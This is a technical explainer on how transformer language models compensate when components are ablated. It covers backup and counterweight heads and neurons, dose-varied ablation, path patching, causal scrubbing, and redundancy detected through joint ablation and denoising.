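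Some of their experiments support this. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the same head reads. The more they added, the less the head contributed, as though its job were already done. They also gave the backup heads in the indirect-object task the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names.

Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda describe this observation as anecdotal. GPT-2 small also can't easily replace its S-inhibition heads. Iterative inference may therefore explain repair for simple tasks such as copying a name, but not for every step of a circuit.

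### Measurements on newer models

Later layers also correct earlier ones when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of successive layers in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions.

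Removing one layer's contribution from the next layer's input often made the next layer switch from opposing that contribution to writing partly in the same direction. This looks like self-repair, and it was strongest in the earlier layers. The researchers warn that removing the whole contribution puts the model in a state it would never reach in normal use, and that the switch may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

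These results suggest that direct effects can be misleading even before any ablation, because the next layer may remove part of what a layer writes. But cosine similarity compares entire vectors, so it doesn't measure how much of a lost logit the next layer restores. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so corrections between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

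Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured compensation in Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement of the opposite truth value and measured how later components responded.

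Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of this response in the three neurons checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and in half the cases it would have moved the result in the opposite direction. Rescaling also can't change the sign of a contribution, but under the strongest intervention the Qwen neuron went from lowering the margin of the right verdict by about 2.9 to raising it by more than 4.

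This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with its opposite, so there was no particular reason for the stream to shrink. They say that rescaling still matters when an ablation deletes a signal, and that researchers should control for it. The two percentages also have different denominators, since one is a share of a head's direct effect and the other is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution.

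Compensation was already present before the models learned to follow instructions. For three of the families, Ahmad and colleagues report how much of the lost margin the backup components restored before and after instruction tuning:

| Model family | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral | 24–25% | 8–11% |

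The percentages fell mainly because the verdict became much stronger. In Mistral it grew about sevenfold, while the strongest backup's contribution less than doubled. These figures are not directly comparable with the 70% in Chinchilla, which included the response of every later layer. Ahmad and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention, and argue from the results that the components they tracked were already opposing the main signal before any ablation.

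A large response to an ablation could be a reaction to the size of the disturbance, regardless of what information was removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing ablation with control disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

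## Whether compensation is triggered by ablation or present all along

An ablation can show that later components changed their output, but not what they contributed beforehand. A backup component may be inactive until the main ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a search for such backups that removes the main heads first, then looks for components whose removal has become more harmful. Alternatively, a component may oppose the main signal all the time, so that removing the signal only ends that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues argue for this second explanation in their October 2026 preprint and call such components counterweights.

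### What a hypothesis loses by leaving the component out

The two readings have different consequences for a hypothesis that doesn't mention the component. Take the primary component P = 3*s* again and pair it with one of three later components:

- an eraser, which writes −0.7P;
- a graded backup, which writes 0.7(3*s* − P);
- a switch, which writes 2.1*s* when P's signal has gone and nothing otherwise.

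If a researcher sets P to zero, the margin falls by 0.9 in all three models, so this ablation can't tell them apart. The hypothesis {P} does very differently, though:

| Omitted component | Normal run: model / {P} | P set to zero: model / {P} |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0.9 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Graded backup or switch | 3 / 3 | 2.1 / 0 |

As before, only the completeness test detects that a hypothesis has left out a backup. A hypothesis that leaves out the eraser, however, is wrong about the normal run. Resampling the eraser raises the mean margin to 333% of the model's and recovers 137% of the loss, a surplus that other omissions could hide.

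### The dose of an ablation

To tell the readings apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal instead of only deleting it. Their true-or-false task pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. They intervened on the one or two main verdict neurons, which they call the core.

Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on a statement and *a′* its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a' - a$, the researchers set the neuron to

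$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The number *λ* is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At −1 it takes its value on the partner statement, which reverses the signal. At 0 it takes the midpoint of these two values, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. For a neuron that takes the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its partner, doses of +1, 0 and −1 give values of 5, 3 and 1.

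The same formula gives the dose of any other replacement value *v*:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here are the doses that a true statement would receive in two made-up pairs, if the neuron's average over the dataset is 3:

| Replacement | Value | Pair with activations 5 and 1 | Pair with activations 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | −7 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Resampled from a true statement | 5 | +1 | +3 |
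| Resampled from a false statement | 1 | −1 | −5 |

Mean ablation removes the signal from the first pair but completely reverses it in the second. Resampling can leave the signal unchanged, reverse it or push it far outside its normal range. The researcher doesn't choose how much the signal changes in any of these methods, and the amount varies from prompt to prompt.

This also happens in real models. On the true-or-false task, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from an even mix of true and false statements roughly amounts to picking a dose of +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave both name movers in layer 9 a median dose close to 0. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

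Averages hide much of this variation. Any fixed replacement value gives the two statements of a pair equal and opposite doses. If later components responded in exact proportion to the dose, their average response would be the same as at dose 0, though the response on a single prompt could still be large in either direction. This might explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

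### A nested intervention and a straight line

Measuring a later component at a given dose takes a second intervention inside the first:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose and record the margin of the right verdict.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose, and record the later component's activation there.
3. Insert that activation into the first run and record the margin again.

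The component's contribution *E* is the first margin minus the second. *E* is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if the component opposes it. For one Gemma neuron, *E* was −1.42 on true statements in the normal run. With the signal reversed, the margin was 1.55 and fell to 1.08 in step 3, so *E* had risen to 0.47.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that *E* follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

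$$E = \text{own} + \gamma \times \text{dose}$$

At dose 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so "own" is the component's contribution from information that reached it by other routes. The slope *γ* measures how strongly the component depends on the core. A counterweight has a negative slope. A component with a positive slope passes the core's signal on, and the preprint calls it a relay.

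A switch would give a flat stretch and then a jump. The three toy components show what the test can distinguish (swapping in the partner's activation reverses a component's output, so *E* is twice what the component adds to the margin):

| Dose | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −4.2 | −2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Graded backup | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Switch, on at dose 0 and below | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

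A straight line with a negative slope is evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that the component opposes the verdict in the normal run, because the eraser and the graded backup both have a slope of −4.2. To test for opposition, the researcher has to look at the component's contribution at dose +1.

### Results in four models

The preprint tests "directions", each a single neuron or a single output pattern of an attention head or MLP. Ahmad and colleagues chose them from the weights alone, keeping those that raise or lower words such as "true", "false" or "fake". The core could influence 81 of them across the four models. Of those, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, comprising 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had no detectable slope and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

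The researchers fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, with separate "own" values for true and false statements, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in these new measurements. The response usually levelled off beyond −1, so they claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

The slopes also had some basis in the weights. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the normal run about as well as it predicted steepness, and it did not predict the slope's sign.

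Many of the counterweights did oppose the right verdict in the normal run, which is direct evidence for the standing reading. Others did not. The fitted lines for three counterweights in Mistral give these contributions:

| Counterweight in Mistral | Normal (+1) | No signal (0) | Reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
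| Output pattern of head 20, layer 22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The first opposes the verdict and stops when the signal reverses. The second contributes almost nothing until the core weakens, like the graded backup. The third already helps before the core weakens and helps more afterward, although its linear fit is poor (R² of 0.44). The preprint counts all three as counterweights because their slopes are negative. A hypothesis about the normal run could leave out the second without much loss, but it would need to include the first.

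The disagreement is thus partly about what "present all along" means. In the graded backup, the connection to P is always active, and it produces zero only because P has supplied the whole answer. Whether we call that a standing connection or a backup that responds to damage, we would predict the same outputs.

### Limits of the evidence

The researchers tested all four models on a single factual task and measured the answer at one token. They also chose directions with a readable connection to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components.

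The held-out doses lie between doses used in the fit, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, not that it is a straight line. Interpolating between the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Adding a quadratic term changed the slopes by less than their standard errors, so the curvature was small and the "law" is best read as a good approximation.

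The case against a switch requires only that the response begin as soon as the core weakens, not that it be exactly linear. The tests' use of averages over hundreds of statement pairs is a bigger problem. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, with these thresholds spread evenly from +1 to −1, its average response would still be a perfect straight line. Plotting the response for individual pairs would help to rule this out. The doubt doesn't affect directions like the first Mistral neuron, whose opposition is already measurable in the normal run.

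Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the normal run and become active only after ablation. The preprint does not yet seem to have any published replies.

### The heads of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object task, where other researchers had already chosen the heads and described their roles. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and took the reversed signal from a prompt with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers after the core, where they can respond to changes in it.

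Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. The other five ranged from −0.084 to −0.018. The preprint labels one of these five, 11.6, a backup head, although Wang and colleagues did not include it among the eight they named. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had no reliable slope.

The best support therefore comes from a head already known for copy suppression. The evidence on the backup heads is weaker, and a negative slope could equally come from a graded backup. The fits also depended somewhat on the normal-run measurement. When the researchers left it out, two of the later heads no longer passed, but a head in layer 8, which cannot read the core at all, did pass.

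The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It gets much of its information about the name movers through 10.7, which was free to change. Including 10.7 in the core made the curve almost straight and steepened the slope from −0.070 to −0.270. A component can therefore look weakly connected to the core because another component has already absorbed most of the change.

### Interaction terms in patching effects

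Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, look at compensation from another angle. They compare two ways of measuring one head. The removal effect is the score lost when the researcher runs the original prompt but gives the head its activation from an altered one. The restoration effect is the score gained when the researcher runs the altered prompt but gives the head its original activation. (In causal mediation analysis, these are the natural and pure indirect effects.) The difference between them is the interaction term:

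$$\text{removal effect} = \text{restoration effect} + \text{interaction}$$

If the later layers only scale and add what they receive, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. For the heads examined, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the head's activation was moved towards its altered value.

The interaction term can be very large. Name mover 9.9 had a restoration effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, but a removal effect of only 0.294, the twelfth largest, so its interaction was −2.281. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration effect but between 15th and 128th by removal effect. A researcher who ranks heads by removal effect could easily leave them out of a circuit.

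Measuring restoration effects would miss other heads. The altered prompts contain three different names, so the heads that detect a repeated name have nothing to detect, and restoring one such head alone has almost no effect. The choice of altered prompt also affects how well the two rankings agree. Their correlation across heads was 0.51 with three-name prompts but 0.92 when the researchers only swapped the names.

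It would be natural to take a negative interaction as the mark of a triggered backup, but a standing suppressor can produce one too. Suppose the altered prompt contains no answer, so that *s* and P are both zero there:

| Later component | Restoration effect of P | Removal effect of P | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded backup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switch, needs an answer in the prompt | 3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
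| Eraser, needs the predicted name in the prompt | 3 | 0.9 | −2.1 |

The switch and the eraser have the same interaction, although only the eraser is active in the normal run. The graded backup compensates just as much but has no interaction. A slope in Ahmad and colleagues' sense therefore measures something different from an interaction term, and neither is enough by itself to show whether compensation is triggered by ablation or present all along.

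It is more informative to measure the later heads with and without the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report these removal effects, where a positive value means that the head helps:

| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Backup 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Backup 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Negative 10.7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Head 10.2 has little effect until the name movers are ablated, as expected of a backup head. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 are harmful in the normal run, as expected if compensation is present all along. But if the ablation only stopped them from doing harm, their effects would rise no higher than zero. Both heads become helpful, so they probably also get the answer through another path.

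Three other backup heads, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had about the same effect in both conditions. They appear to be neither triggered nor released, and may do the same work alongside the name movers but be more noticeable once the name movers' larger contributions are removed. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes for 10.1 and 10.10 were also close to zero, so the two studies agree on these two heads despite using different interventions.

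The rest of the model can also add to the damage from an ablation. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

### How much each mechanism restores

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* estimates how much of the repair comes from weaker copy suppression. After the researchers zeroed ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of that 0.97 and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation. When they zeroed twenty or more heads, the backup response contributed at least twice as much as weaker copy suppression.

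The backup term covers every head and MLP outside the two named groups, so it also includes neurons that erase less after the ablation. These figures therefore don't show that triggered backups caused most of the compensation. The 0.32 is better read as the part that definitely comes from standing suppression.

How much of the damage is repaired when copy-suppression heads reduce their opposition depends heavily on the model. In the smallest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, these heads normally subtracted about 1.1 from the logit difference. In the largest, with 12 billion, they subtracted only 0.2, so they had much less opposition to remove. After damage that lowered the logit difference by 0.5 in each model, this reduction left 27% of the loss unrepaired in the small model and nearly 90% in the large one. A finding about standing opposition in one model may therefore be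 a poor guide to its importance in another.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling by the final normalisation made up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution. The estimates differ largely because the first involves rescaling the whole logit, and the second only a single neuron's smaller contribution. In Qwen, a rescaling of about 2% changed the later neuron's contribution by only 0.06 out of a total change of 5.79, or 1.1%. The 4.5% maximum came from a dose of −7, and at −1 the figure never exceeded 0.6%. Both estimates could be correct for the same model, since rescaling can restore much of a lost logit while explaining almost none of a particular neuron's response.

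## Restricting which paths are resampled

Resampling a head changes both what the head sends to the output and how later components respond. Path patching separates these effects by replacing what the head sends along chosen routes through the network and keeping its original value everywhere else. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching as an alternative to replacing whole components, which can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

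### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output. The researcher chooses one attention head as the sender and a later point in the model as the receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, which the model converts into logits, or the query, key or value input of one or more later heads. How well a query matches each token's key determines how much the head attends to that token, and the values hold the information that the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

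For the sentence about Mary and John, the procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run a replacement prompt with three unrelated names and store the sender's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender at its replacement value and all other heads at their original values. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation, and record what arrives at the receiver.
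4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and read the logit difference.

The result is an average over more than 200 prompt pairs. If the receiver is the final stream, step 4 only turns that stream into logits.

| Part of the model | Step 3: sender to receiver | Step 4: receiver to output |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Replacement value | Original value |
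| Other attention heads | Original values | Recomputed |
| MLPs and normalisation | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Receiver | Recomputed and recorded | Recorded value |

In this version of path patching, the MLPs between the sender and the receiver can respond. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes path patching as "leaving the rest of the network untouched", which isn't quite true here. Wang and colleagues never intervened on MLPs, and in effect treated them as part of the connections between heads. Their direct effect is therefore broader than the one in the self-repair equation, which holds every later component fixed.

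In the model with a primary component P and a backup K, P writes 3*s* and K writes 0.7(3*s* − P), which is 0 in a normal run. Suppose K is an attention head and the researcher resamples P only on its direct path to the output. K stays at 0, so the output is 3*s′*. The margin is then 3 or −3 with equal probability, so its mean falls from 3 to 0. This drop of 3 is P's full direct effect, whereas unrestricted resampling lowers the mean margin by only 0.9.

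If K is an MLP, however, Wang and colleagues' procedure recomputes it, and the drop is 0.9 again, even though the model's arithmetic is the same. In a real model, Chinchilla 7B, almost all of the repair after researchers resampled attention layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less, so holding only the attention heads fixed would have left most of that repair in place. Excluding all repair requires holding the MLPs fixed as well.

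### Repair beyond the receiver

Even the attention heads stay fixed only up to the receiver. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, they changed those queries and then let all later heads recompute, so the backup and negative heads could respond to the name movers' new output. The test isolated the connection from sender to name mover, but the measured change in the logit difference still included any later repair.

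With several receivers, the procedure calculates each one's new input separately while the others keep their original outputs. For example, a change in name mover 9.9 can't alter the query that name mover 10.0 receives, although it could in an unrestricted run. Wang and colleagues note that heads in these classes do affect one another. To find what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, they instead replaced the heads' whole outputs and recomputed everything downstream. Reversing only the information about the repeated name's position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the information about which name it was lowered it to 1.77, so position matters more.

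Path patching is more useful when one component has opposite effects along different paths. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raise the logit difference through the values of the S-inhibition heads but lower it through their keys. Resampling either head as a whole would show only the net effect, so a researcher can miss the cancellation even when testing a single head.

### Hypotheses about sets of paths

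Testing one connection at a time is a good way to look for a circuit. To confirm one, researchers typically replace many components at once, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching so that it could be used for confirmation too. They state a hypothesis as a list of the paths from input to output that matter, then test it by giving every other path a replacement input.

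One component can lie on both kinds of path, so the method first rewrites the network. If several later components read the same output, each gets its own copy, together with copies of everything that went into it. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original, but every path now starts from a separate copy of the input. For the primary-and-backup model, the result is

$$\text{output} = 3s_1 + 0.7\,(3s_2 - 3s_3)$$

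Here $s_1$ is the answer P sends directly to the output, $s_2$ is the answer K reads for itself, and $s_3$ is the answer K receives through P. In a normal run all three equal *s*. The researcher can set any of them to *s′* without changing the others.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect (AUE), the input-by-input measure from the sum example. They divide it by the average total effect (ATE), the same measure with every path resampled:

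$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}\right) \times 100\%$$

In this model the ATE is 3. The claim that P doesn't matter on any path has an AUE of 0.9, so it explains 70% of the behaviour. The narrower claim that P's direct path doesn't matter has an AUE of 3 and explains none of it, because K no longer compensates for the resampling of P.

Real networks have too many paths to test individually. If a path through each layer of GPT-2 small can use one of twelve heads or none, and then either use or skip the MLP, the model has $13^{12} \times 2^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the calculation manageable by giving all the omitted paths the same replacement input, which lets the software reuse many intermediate results. Each run therefore needs only two inputs, whereas the most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker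 in *Causal scrubbing* needed up to 51. Path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing in which the researcher makes no claim about what each component represents.

### Refining an account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, an induction head helps predict "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head marks "athan" as having followed "N", and when "N" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that mark and copies "athan".

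The experiment measured the loss of a two-layer transformer with no MLPs on 100,000 passages of web text. A score of 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than the claim that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that the loss is unchanged on every token.

In the simplest version of the explanation, the induction heads get their queries and values straight from the tokens and their keys from the previous-token head. When the researchers imposed only one of these restrictions at a time, the results ranged from 48.7% to 64.1%. Imposing all three explained just 28.2%. They then revised the hypothesis in stages:

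| Additional information the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| The same tokens after processing by the first layer's heads | 48.6% |
| Several recent tokens, to match longer patterns | 55.2% |
| Which earlier tokens are likely to be repeated | 73.5% |

The last revision came from looking at individual predictions. Resampling the omitted paths of induction head 1.5 raised the loss on words like "Newport" when they had appeared before. The head also seemed to copy words that tend to recur, whether or not the surrounding text matched, which the researchers call parroting.

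Some tokens became easier to predict. One passage mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. The intact model predicted "Folk" after the second "Newport". The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on "Jazz". The AUE counts such improvements as unexplained changes, so they don't offset the damage on other tokens.

*Causal scrubbing* reports a similar pattern for a model of the same type. A simple account of induction recovered 35% of the loss, and a revised account with longer patterns and extra paths recovered 86%. That score compares average losses on tokens where induction is likely to help, so we can't conclude from the percentages that the revised account is better than the one that reached 73.5%. But both sets of results are good evidence that the simple account leaves out much of what these heads do.

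This method doesn't always remove self-repair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the next number should probably be somewhat larger. They ranked the 144 heads by resampling each one on all its paths, which measures total effect because every later component can respond. Keeping the top two heads and resampling the others explained 72.8% of the behaviour, and keeping the top eight explained 98.0%, so those eight are almost sufficient. But a head with a strong backup could have ranked too low, because the backup would have hidden some of the damage from resampling it.

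### What restricting the paths costs

A component's direct effect doesn't show how the model would behave without it. P and the name movers in GPT-2 small all have large direct effects, but backups compensate for much of their loss. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs the unrestricted result, because the backups will still be there after the edit.

Restricting the paths can also hide those backups. The hypothesis that only P's direct path matters explains 100% of the behaviour, even though it leaves out K. Similarly, Wang and colleagues recognised the backup name movers only after knocking out the main ones.

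Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and illustrate it with a majority vote. Suppose five identical components vote on the answer and a hypothesis includes only three of them. Those three are sufficient to decide the vote, so resampling the other two never changes the result, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it omits two components that take part. The researchers expect a similar problem when correlated rules of thumb feed into a function that levels off, since a few strong ones can be enough to reach its limit.

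Another drawback is that the patched run combines activations that never occur together. The model with the eraser, in which N = −0.7P, is an extreme example. Its normal margin is 0.9. If the researcher resamples P on its direct path and P writes the wrong answer, N still subtracts 2.1*s*, as though P had written the right one. The margin is then −3 − 2.1 = −5.1, far outside the model's normal range. The mean margin falls by 3, from 0.9 to −2.1, so the claim that P's direct path doesn't matter has a proportion explained of −233%.

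Something similar could happen with negative head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. If a researcher replaces only what the name movers send to the output, the new values may support "Tom" while head 10.7 still suppresses "Mary" in response to a prediction that no longer reaches the output. This doesn't invalidate the measurement of the name movers' direct effect, but it makes the patched model's answer a poor guide to what the unpatched model would output.

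Unrestricted resampling can also create unusual combinations and pass them on to every later component. Path patching at least lets the components outside the chosen paths keep their ordinary inputs. Choosing the replacement carefully also helps. In the experiment with numbers, GPT-2 small normally gives 88.1% of its probability to numerical completions, and this share did not change when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave all the heads activations from a prompt with a different number. It fell to 26.9% when they corrupted the number with random noise instead.

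A poor choice of paths can produce repair that isn't needed. Suppose the researcher resamples what P sends to K but leaves P's direct path alone. Half the time, K receives the wrong answer from P and writes 4.2*s* to correct it, although the output already has the right answer. This raises the margin to 7.2 in those cases and the mean margin from 3 to 5.1. A hypothesis that leaves out this connection could look better than it should if the extra margin makes up for losses elsewhere. This may have happened in Variengien's scrubbing of the indirect-object circuit.

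### Cancelling paths that share an input

Path patching doesn't solve the problem of components that cancel within a single run. In the three-component model, B writes 2*s* and N writes −2*s*. By default, both get the same replacement input, so they still cancel, and the hypothesis that only A's path matters explains 100%.

Testing B and N separately would reveal that both affect the output. If the researcher resamples only B, the output changes by 4 half the time. The AUE is 2, so the claim that B doesn't matter explains just 33%. The result for N is the same.

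Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that paths which cancel each other can count as unimportant as a group. Their example is a layer that erases information from the residual stream because it is irrelevant or harmful on the tested data. The original information and its erasure each affect the output, but their sum doesn't. They stress that this conclusion applies only to the tested data, because the paths may not cancel on other inputs.

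They also have a more general reason for sharing the input. Suppose three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages their outputs. If all three outputs are replaced using the same input, the average is the quantity's value on a real input, but if each is replaced using a different input, the average may be a value the later component never normally receives.

This default makes path patching more vulnerable to cancellation than causal scrubbing. Unless the researcher changes it, two omitted components share one input throughout the network, so they can keep cancelling. In causal scrubbing, omitted components that feed different nodes usually get different replacements and stop cancelling.

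### Holding the final LayerNorm scale fixed

Freezing all the later heads and MLPs still leaves one possible source of repair, the final LayerNorm scale *S*. Wang and colleagues recomputed *S*, so the direct effects they measured include any repair from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda isolated this repair by freezing the later components and comparing the results with *S* frozen and with *S* free to change.

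In the earlier example with a residual stream of (4, 3), the logit was 8 and one head wrote (1, 0). Now suppose a second head also writes (1, 0), and the researcher removes the contributions of one or both:

| Heads removed | Logit lost, scale fixed | Logit lost, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | 2 | 0.93 |
| Both | 4 | 2.45 |

With the scale fixed, the joint effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects, so a logit can be divided among the components that contribute to it. When the scale is recomputed, the separate losses add up to only 1.86, less than the joint loss of 2.45.

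Recomputing the scale doesn't always make the damage look smaller. Take a logit difference *d* to which a head contributes *c*. If the resampled head contributes nothing, the new difference is

$$\frac{S}{S'}\,(d - c)$$

where *S′* is the new scale. Suppose *d* is 3 and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.1. If *c* is 2, the result is 1.1 instead of 1, so rescaling repairs a little of the loss. If *c* is 4, the result is −1.1 instead of −1, so rescaling makes the loss slightly worse. A smaller scale amplifies whichever answer is ahead after the replacement.

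The fixed scale is also artificial, because it can produce vectors that the unmodified model never could. LayerNorm normally gives its output a standard length, which is 1 in the example. After one head's contribution is removed, the stream is (3, 3), and dividing it by the old scale of 5 gives a vector of length 0.85. A fixed scale is therefore right for measuring what a head writes, but predicting the logits the model would actually give requires recomputing the scale.

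### Which question each choice answers

In the primary-and-backup model, different choices of paths give mean margins from 0 to 5.1. They are answers to different questions:

| Paths that the researcher resamples | Mean margin | Question |
|---|---|---|
| P to the output | 0 | How much of the answer does P supply directly in a normal run? |
| Every path from P | 2.1 | How well does the model do without P's information? |
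| P to K | 5.1 | How does K respond when only K receives the wrong answer from P? |
| K's own reading of the answer | 0.9 | How much does K depend on information that doesn't come from P? |
| Every path through K | 3 | Is P's direct path enough to produce the normal answer? |

Resampling P's direct path is the right test for a claim about which component produces the answer, but a claim about what would happen after removing P requires resampling all of its paths. Reporting both results is better than choosing one, because the gap of 2.1 between them measures the self-repair, which neither result shows by itself.

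## Testing components jointly and letting an adversary extend the hypothesis

Path patching can stop a backup from responding, but it doesn't identify which backups exist. Removing components one at a time often doesn't either, because if two components can each do the same job, removing one leaves the other to do it, and both look unimportant.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how large the error can be in the indirect-object circuit. Starting from a mean logit difference of 2.57, the researchers set groups of heads to zero:

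| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together caused a drop almost twice the sum of their separate drops. Removing all the heads in one class didn't reveal this, because the model could still use the other class. For random groups of the same size, the joint drop was roughly the sum of the separate ones.

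A researcher who doesn't know the classes in advance has to find the right combination. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets, so testing every set is impossible.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can detect some redundancy without removing components jointly if they measure the effect of restoring a component (denoising) as well as the effect of removing it (noising).

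The logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* make it easy to see why the two directions disagree. Suppose a component has two inputs, each of which is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one:

| Gate | Original prompt | One input corrupted | Altered prompt | One input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

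Either input of an OR gate is enough on its own, so corrupting one input changes nothing, but restoring one changes the output. An AND gate needs both inputs, so corrupting one changes the output, but restoring one does not. An ADDER gate responds to both tests. Running both tests therefore finds the inputs of all three gates and distinguishes the gates.

Searches that only remove connections, such as ACDC, tend to keep only one input to an OR gate. Removing the first input leaves the output intact, so the search discards it. Removing the second would then destroy the output, so the search keeps it. Testing the inputs in a different order could give a different circuit that works equally well.

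This may partly explain why *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* got different circuits from repeated ACDC runs on the same kind of input, even though the circuits did the same job. The paper suggests keeping the connections that most runs select, which gives a more stable circuit but not necessarily a complete one. If three runs each keep one input of a two-input OR gate, at least two of them keep the same input, so the final circuit includes that input and omits the other.

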